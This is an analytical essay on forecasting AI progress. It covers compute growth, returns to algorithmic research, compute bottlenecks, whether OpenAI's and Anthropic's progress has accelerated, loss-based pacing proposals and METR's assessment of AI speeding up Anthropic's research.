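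Fourfold growth is extremely fast for a technology that depends on physical construction. Epoch AI puts peak annual growth at 2 times for mobile phone adoption, 1.5 times for solar installation and 3.3 times for human genome sequencing. A later Epoch AI study, *AI in 2030*, still found continued growth feasible. It said the most credible causes of a break in the trend were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which could speed growth up. Three of these had become concerns by November 2026: investors were nervous, voters wanted limits on data centres, and chips were scarce. An agreement between companies or governments to limit the pace of AI would count as regulation here, and could end the trend even if chips were plentiful.

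Nothing in 2026 has shown that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is out of reach. If the largest run in January 2027 uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 3.4 times a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. But the study was about what is feasible, and developers have recently chosen to train many of their best models with far less compute than they could have used.

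Dean's forecast from April 2025 is easier to check because it gives figures for each year. He expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027, and the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4 times a year as its share of the total increased.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
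| Leading company's average stock in 2025 | 1 million | OpenAI: 0.4 million at the start, 1.7 million at the end |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI: about $16 billion |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI: $50 billion planned |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | $720–740 billion by four companies, not all of it for AI |
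| Largest run, April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Anthropic, from January 2027: 1.5 × 10²⁷ (Nesov's guess) |

Dean's forecasts for the world and the leading company have held up very well, and growth in 2026 has probably been faster than he expected. His forecast for the largest run looks more than ten times too high, but this comparison is much less certain because another developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it. Dean assumed that the leading company would use about 40% of its compute for training runs. The gap suggests that developers have put more of their chips into experiments, synthetic data and serving customers than into one very large run.

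Greenblatt forecast compute growth for the largest training run alone. He expected it to slow from about 4.5 times a year to 3.5, or possibly much less. He got 3.5 by multiplying yearly growth in spending (2.6 times) by yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.35 times). Nesov's guess implies threefold growth for Anthropic, which is closer to Greenblatt's figure than to the fivefold trend, and Greenblatt was sensible to warn that growth could be lower. He also expects compute growth to slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reach their limits.

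That date agrees with most of the calculations here. Chips on order and sites under construction can probably keep the world's new computing power growing at least twofold a year until 2028, though a financial crisis could end that growth sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow three- to fourfold a year for about as long by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The largest training run could keep growing at that rate until about 2030, because it now uses so little of the total. After that, threefold growth in any of the three would require AI to make the world economy grow much faster than it does today.

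## Whether algorithmic progress can keep its pace

Algorithmic progress is harder to forecast than growth in compute. Compute depends on money, chips and electricity, which forecasters can roughly count in advance. Algorithmic progress depends on how many useful ideas remain, which nobody can count, and how quickly researchers can find and test them. Economists have, however, measured how much research other industries needed to sustain progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady improvement has needed ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

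### How research input becomes efficiency

Most work on this question uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is the research input per year (the number of researchers, for example) and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. The exponent λ describes how much a larger effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

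For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, I^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Writing g for a growth rate, this means that λ × g_I = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_I = r × g_I

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. Each doubling of research input produces r doublings of efficiency. During steady growth, cumulative input (all the research done so far) grows at the same rate as yearly input, so r applies to both.

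Suppose cumulative research input doubles each year and efficiency triples. Tripling is log₂ 3 = 1.58 doublings, so r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative input, is about 1.6. If cumulative input then grows only 1.3-fold a year, efficiency grows about 1.5-fold a year (1.3^1.58). Research becomes less productive per unit of effort in both cases, but in the first case effort grows fast enough to make up for it.

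A slowdown in research spending takes several years to have its full effect, because earlier research still counts. In the same example with λ = 1, if the laboratory stopped increasing its yearly research input, its cumulative input would grow 1.5-fold in the next year, then 1.33-fold, 1.25-fold and 1.2-fold. Efficiency growth would fall from 3-fold a year to 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold, 1.4-fold and 1.3-fold over the same four years.

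### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues also used methods that allow for random jumps in progress and for growth that isn't steady. For the chess engine Stockfish, they converted 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency gains, and they measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. For four other kinds of software, they had only one long-run growth rate each, so they combined it with broad prior assumptions about λ and β. They measured research input for those four by the number of people publishing papers in the field.

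| Field | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (samples only) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 (from the standard error) |
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 (from the standard error, assuming research helps) |

The SAT estimate is probably too high. It assumes solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, but the 20-year comparison of old and new solvers implies that efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.16 to 1.2 a year. At that rate, simple division gives an r of about 2 instead of 4.2.

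Simple division can also be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, so division gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the result of the fuller analysis. In computer vision, the two methods agree. The value of 1.6 in the example for language models also comes from simple division. If it is too high by the same factor as Stockfish's, the correct value is about 0.5.

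The data give only weak evidence that research input affects progress. In the US economy, research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 yearly observations provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. With these data, Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that λ was zero, meaning that extra researchers had no effect. They could rule it out for Stockfish (p = 0.004), but its developers may have run more tests when they saw promising ideas, so progress may have caused some of the increase in input.

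For language models, the answer depends first on the disputed rate of progress. Keeping the invented assumption that research input doubles every year, the rates discussed earlier give these values:

| Efficiency growth per year | r | Efficiency growth if input growth falls to 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Raising the estimated rate of progress from 3 to 10 times a year therefore multiplies r by about 2.1, if input growth is the same. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho says the correction should raise existing estimates "several-fold", which is more than the formula supports. Ho's full range for the rate of progress, 2 to 50 times a year, gives an r between 1 and 5.6.

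The estimate of r depends just as much on how the input is measured. If efficiency grows threefold a year and the relevant input is experiment compute, which also grew about threefold a year at OpenAI, r is 1. If the relevant input is instead the number of researchers, which grows by half each year, r is 2.7. A narrow measure, such as the staff of a few leading laboratories, often grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a small base, which lowers the estimate of r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r unless their workforces grew at the same rate.

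In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. They start from the estimate for computer vision and an unpublished Epoch AI analysis that suggested r is at least as high for language models. They argue that gains from post-training might double r, and that new capabilities, which efficiency measures partly miss, might double it again. The case for the first doubling relies partly on Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold yearly progress in post-training, so little evidence supports the upper half of their range.

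Most estimates of r may also be too high because they attribute the whole efficiency gain to research, when part of it comes from larger training runs, which make scale-dependent methods more valuable. If research input doubled each year, r would be 1.7 with Forethought's overall efficiency growth rate of 3.3 times a year, but only 0.9 with its rate for runs of a fixed size. Ho considers this a serious flaw in existing models, though it matters less if most gains come from better data.

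Returns to research can't stay constant forever, because a fixed amount of computing can do only so much. Eth and Davidson try to gauge how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. They cite estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over 30 years. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1,500 times as much. If developers' efficiency grew threefold a year, they would need almost seven years to close that gap.

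The comparison with the brain is loose, since evolution shaped the brain before any learning began, and people and language models are good at different things. The brain also may not be the most efficient learner possible. But the comparison at least doesn't suggest a physical limit that would stop progress in the next few years.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The NanoGPT speedrun has recorded algorithmic progress step by step. Programmers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on fixed data, in the shortest time. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It stalled until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026, it was 1 minute 25.56 seconds.

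This is a 15-fold gain in roughly the competition's first eight months, and a 2.1-fold gain in the following 14. The later gain is 1.9 times a year, the same rate Patel and Han found at fixed compute. Measured from July 2025, when the stall ended, the rate is about 3 times a year. The easiest gains clearly came first, but progress may not have kept slowing since then.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. This long-run average can't show whether recent gains took more work than earlier ones, because for that we need to know how much effort went into each.

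METR (2026) estimated this effort in July by interviewing two of the most active contributors and asking a language model to judge how long each improvement had taken. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour. The average speed-up from each record and the human effort behind it had not changed much since January 2025. METR was somewhat surprised, because it had expected the effort to rise.

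We can compare this with what the model of research predicts. If λ is 1, the effort needed for each further 1% gain in efficiency grows in proportion to all the effort so far. With r at 1.6, after a 2.1-fold gain in efficiency, each 1% would take about 60% more effort, for example 19 hours instead of 12. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in two interviews and a language model's guesses. With r at 0.8, as for Stockfish, the effort would have risen 2.5-fold, and that would be harder to miss. The speedrun is therefore weak evidence against a low r, but it can't show that ideas aren't getting harder to find.

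The effort might also have stayed level because contributors had better coding tools or could borrow more ideas from elsewhere. In April, METR (2026) classified the records by how deep the change was and where the idea came from. Some contributors upgraded a software library or changed one setting. Others adapted published designs, and a few invented new methods. One new method, the Muon optimizer, produced the third record, and developers have since adopted it widely. Another, paired head attention, produced the 58th, so contributors were still finding original ideas long after the early records. AI agents have set records too, but in a test by Prime Intellect they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

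Some speedrun methods work outside the competition. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that many of the latest improvements to nanochat came from speedrun code. But speedrun models are far smaller than frontier models, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale, cautions that the competition misses gains that appear only in large runs. Contributors can also tailor a method to the benchmark. The data are fixed, so the record excludes data improvements, which may be the largest source of progress in language models. Each run takes less than two minutes, so contributors can test almost any idea cheaply, while a frontier laboratory may need millions of dollars of compute to test one.

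### When experiments limit research

The model so far treats research input as a single quantity, but a laboratory combines researchers' work with experiment compute. If compute became scarce, researchers might design fewer, better experiments, or they might simply wait for chips. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

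F is the combined research input, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits F however plentiful the other is. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

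The table shows what happens to research input when labour increases and compute stays the same, if both have equal weight.

| σ | Input with 10 times the labour | Input with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

With σ at 0.5, extra labour can at most double research input, a limit called the compute bottleneck. This limit matters most for forecasts in which AI systems provide the extra labour, but it also determines how much a chip shortage would slow human researchers.

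Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute per employee. A 10% rise in relative wages leads to about 28% more compute per employee if σ is 2.58, and to almost no increase if σ is near zero.

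They estimated σ in two ways. When they measured experiment compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour were strong substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

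The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the size of frontier models rose. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute and staff were substitutes. But a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If staff could easily have replaced those experiments, companies would have shifted their spending towards staff.

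Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. They took that ratio from a report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. A different constant ratio would give the same σ. But the true ratio probably varied a lot, as OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5 to the smaller GPT-5 suggests.

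The assumption is a bigger problem for the version with frontier experiments, because it makes the number of possible full-scale experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu say this estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The assumption also builds training compute into the quantity they are trying to explain. When they control for training compute, the regression explains 98% of the variation, leaving little for relative wages to explain, so the near-zero σ may follow largely from how they constructed the data.

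The higher estimate is not robust either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value of 0.89 would mean that compute and labour are mild complements.

The history of algorithmic progress gives a further reason to doubt the strictest version of the bottleneck. Suppose σ were zero, research needed full-scale experiments, and the number of those experiments had stayed constant. Research input would then have stayed constant too. If ideas were also getting harder to find, efficiency growth should have slowed, as in the example of a laboratory that stops increasing its research input. No estimate shows such a slowdown, although the estimates are noisy enough to hide a mild one. Researchers must have had more full-scale experiments than the assumption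 allows, learned a lot from smaller ones, or worked in a field where ideas weren't getting much harder to find.

Eth and Davidson argue that small experiments can produce much of the algorithmic progress. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and research on prompting or on the software around a model requires little model training. Their argument is weaker for methods like reasoning training, which help only large models.

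### How far a compute slowdown would slow algorithms

Slower growth in compute could slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Researchers would have less compute for experiments than they otherwise would, and smaller training runs would benefit less from methods that work better at larger scale. A rough calculation can combine these effects.

The table gives the eventual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency if growth in compute slows. It assumes that efficiency and experiment compute each initially grow 3-fold a year, the largest training runs 4-fold and research labour 1.33-fold. Growth in both experiment and training compute then falls to 1.5-fold a year, about the rate at which the computing power of each year's new chips would grow if spending on them stayed level. In the last column, efficiency would initially grow only 1.9-fold a year if training runs stayed the same size, and larger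 runs account for the rest of the 3-fold growth.

| What limits research | Efficiency growth if no gains depend on scale | Efficiency growth if some gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Labour and experiment compute, equal weight (σ = 1) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Experiment compute alone | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In the middle row, research input initially grows by the square root of 3 × 1.33, or twofold a year, so r is about 1.6. After the slowdown, input grows by the square root of 1.5 × 1.33, or 1.41-fold a year, and efficiency grows 1.7-fold. Scale dependence lowers the 1.7 only slightly, because most of the loss comes from running fewer experiments.

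Neither labour nor experiment compute is likely to be the only limit on algorithmic progress. Researchers at OpenAI seem to have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on, but researchers can also choose better experiments and use smaller ones. If efficiency now grows threefold a year, it is therefore reasonable to expect growth of 1.5 to 2 times a year after the slowdown. If it now grows tenfold, the middle row without scale dependence gives 3.2 times a year.

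The outcome also depends on which kind of compute slows down. If experiment compute and the largest run both grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory can run stops falling. If experiment compute slows to that rate while the largest run keeps growing by a factor of 3.5, the number falls 57% a year. This could happen around 2029, when growth in the world's chip supply may slow while the largest run can still grow. A laboratory could avoid this decline by keeping its training runs smaller, as Anthropic did with most of its 2026 models.

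Data could run short even if compute doesn't, and Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate possible bottleneck. It is a serious one if most efficiency gains have come from better data. Researchers could also get in each other's way if too many work at once. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that research is hard to divide up and recombine, which could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers.

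Algorithmic efficiency can probably keep growing threefold a year for as long as laboratories increase their experiment compute about threefold a year, which the supply of chips should allow until around 2028. Efficiency growth would then slow over several years, because earlier research would still contribute to progress. The threefold pace could last longer if AI systems add enough research labour and that labour can replace experiments.

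## Whether progress is speeding up, and how much of that is due to AI

Extending a growth rate into the future makes sense only if the rate has been steady. But capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. If AI tools caused the speed-up, progress could keep accelerating as the tools improve. If it came from a one-time change in training methods, progress may settle at a new, constant rate.

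### The 2024 break in capability scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but only by 40%, and the change came in October.

The size of the ECI break depends on old models with uncertain scores. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 119, with an interval of 104 to 122. A newer fit by Epoch AI, which relies less on early models, shows the frontier rising in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

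Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. The paper fitted each curve to earlier data, predicted scores over the next six months, and repeated this, adding newer models each time. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

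On each of these measures, several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress changed speed once or is still accelerating.

The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up. Still, the three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks whose answers can't be checked this way may not have sped up as much.

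### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of the base models (models after pretraining but before post-training) behind 13 OpenAI systems, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and a METR colleague fitted the losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 per year before then and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

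The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%. At these rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to mid-November 2026, more than it did over the previous four years.

Scaling laws make a speed-up in progress surprising. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the usual finding that loss follows a power law as compute grows. The gap between the loss and its floor is proportional to C^(−α), where C is here effective compute and α is about 0.15 with the Chinchilla values. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the yearly fall in loss should get smaller. With 12-fold yearly growth, a gap of 0.50 would shrink by 0.16 in the first year, 0.11 in the second and 0.07 in the third.

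For loss to fall faster, effective compute has to grow much faster. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, loss falls at a rate of α × (L − E) × ln g. The gap L − E can only have narrowed since 2022, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, ln g has to rise at least sevenfold, which means raising g to at least the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining was growing 12-fold a year before the speed-up, it would now have to grow at least 36 million-fold a year. If it is growing 12-fold a year now, it was growing only about 1.4-fold a year before.

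The second case is far more believable. Better methods can also raise α, but the move from LSTMs to Transformers raised it by only about 40% in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. There is also direct evidence of a slow period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, and that GPT-5.5 is close to GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have used its efficiency gains in those years to make base models cheaper to run instead of better at prediction. Much of the sevenfold ratio therefore comes from how little OpenAI's base models improved before 2026.

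Anthropic's record fits this explanation, because a company without a long pause would be expected to show a smaller change in how fast its loss falls. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and METR then added a comparison to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss values can't be compared directly.

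### Delayed research and measurement problems

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, makes the fullest case that a pause in scaling explains OpenAI's recent progress. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before Spud. gw argues that once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and use the computing capacity it had built up. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or two further increases in scale. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but treats it as the null hypothesis.

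METR's two lines imply that loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026. If a backlog caused the recent drop, loss should soon return to falling at roughly that rate or more slowly, so a continued fall of 0.15 a year through 2027 would rule out a backlog as the main cause. AI tools and a backlog could both have contributed, since coding agents may have helped OpenAI's engineers fix whatever was holding pretraining back.

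Measurement problems could also explain some of the bend. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually difficult sample would tend to raise all the losses together. A bigger concern is that the sample is code from a single company. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives choosing how much code to include in the training data as an example of work that still improves pretraining. More code could lower loss on OpenAI's test without making a model much better at predicting other text. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

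OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens are 5% longer on average and a model predicts the text as well as before, each token carries 5% more information, so a loss of 0.50 per token becomes 0.525. That increase is larger than a year's progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change would make progress between 2023 and 2025 look too slow and inflate the sevenfold ratio. But OpenAI made the switch in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026.

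### Equal loss, different capability

The ECI doesn't show a second break in early 2026, and neither does the METR Capability Index (MCI), according to Techkoll. Loss alone would suggest that OpenAI made very little progress from 2023 to 2025 and then a burst of it, while the ECI alone would suggest rapid progress from 2024 onwards.

Post-training explains the first half of this mismatch. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses but ECI scores of 126 and 152, an even wider gap than between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed loss.

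Better pretraining raises scores too. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, had a lower loss than GPT-4 and scores 11 points higher, at 137. The rapid fall in loss in 2026 should therefore have made capability scores rise faster.

On 5 December, METR researchers offered a possible reason why this didn't happen. Pretraining loss measures one prediction at a time, so a model can't work through a problem first, whereas on most benchmarks a reasoning model can write many tokens before it answers. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use these extra tokens, and that the balance between this skill and base model quality has shifted over time at OpenAI. If OpenAI mainly improved the use of extra tokens in 2024 and 2025, and base models in 2026, capability scores could have kept rising at a steady rate.

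METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. The idea only works if gains from extra tokens slowed in 2026, just as base models began to improve faster. The indices may also be missing a real speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that scores like these may tend to form straight lines because researchers design new benchmarks in response to new models, and developers then train their models in response to the benchmarks.

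### Using loss to pace development

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to support a proposal for slowing down. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss still applies when better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with fewer FLOP. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a compute limit at that level would not have stopped them.

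Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, partly because it misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica reports two further objections from Anthropic. A loss limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which creates its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

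OpenAI's history supports the first of Anthropic's objections. A limit set at GPT-4's loss in March 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but hardly constrained most of OpenAI's other models until 2026. In that time OpenAI gained about 26 ECI points. For the second objection, if efficiency tripled during a one-year limit, a developer could train a model with three times the effective compute as soon as the limit ended, without buying more chips.

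*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. Auditors would notice this trick, but might find it harder to judge an unusual tokenizer or a model trained to predict several tokens at once.

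Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think auditors could handle obvious cheating and that a delay would be worth having even if some progress caught up afterwards. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, so that unused improvements don't pile up. They also think post-training alone could plausibly turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a limit on loss would not stop AI from speeding up research.

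### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out whether AI is already having this effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives many of the details. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

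METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this conclusion partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised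 by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration Anthropic's training compute was growing 4-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute would have been growing by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, and a 1.9-fold speed-up raises that to 2.05. If compute still contributes 0.60, efficiency has to contribute the other 1.45, which means growing 28-fold a year. With the 1.4-fold estimate, efficiency has to grow about 8-fold a year.

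A rate of 28 times a year is well above most estimates of progress at the frontier, though within Anson Ho's range of 2 to 50, so the 1.4-fold estimate fits other evidence on algorithmic progress better. But AECI may not follow effective compute this closely, especially when post-training improves quickly.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. AI contributes mostly by helping human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR they saw "signs of life" in more autonomous AI work on the most important parts of training, but AI could not yet make highly significant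 contributions there by itself.

Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and it notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

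Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but not yet a twofold one. According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

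### Late reasoning training as a rival explanation

A different explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that its pseudonymous author still updates. The ECI break in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning, the pace of the industry as a whole should have doubled twice, but it has not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's break may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

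Epoch AI's scores for models up to December 2025 support the claim about 2024. These rates are rough because each compares only two models.

| Developer | Earlier period | ECI points per year | Later period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |

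But the same scores are a problem for the rest of the explanation. Before its own speed-up, Anthropic was already improving almost as fast as OpenAI did with reasoning training. In dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's scores now rise by about 29 AECI points a year. If AECI and ECI points are about the same size, that is roughly twice OpenAI's rate after 2024, so a delayed copy of OpenAI's speed-up would not be enough to explain it. The two scales may differ, though, and METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 suggests that AECI exaggerates the change.

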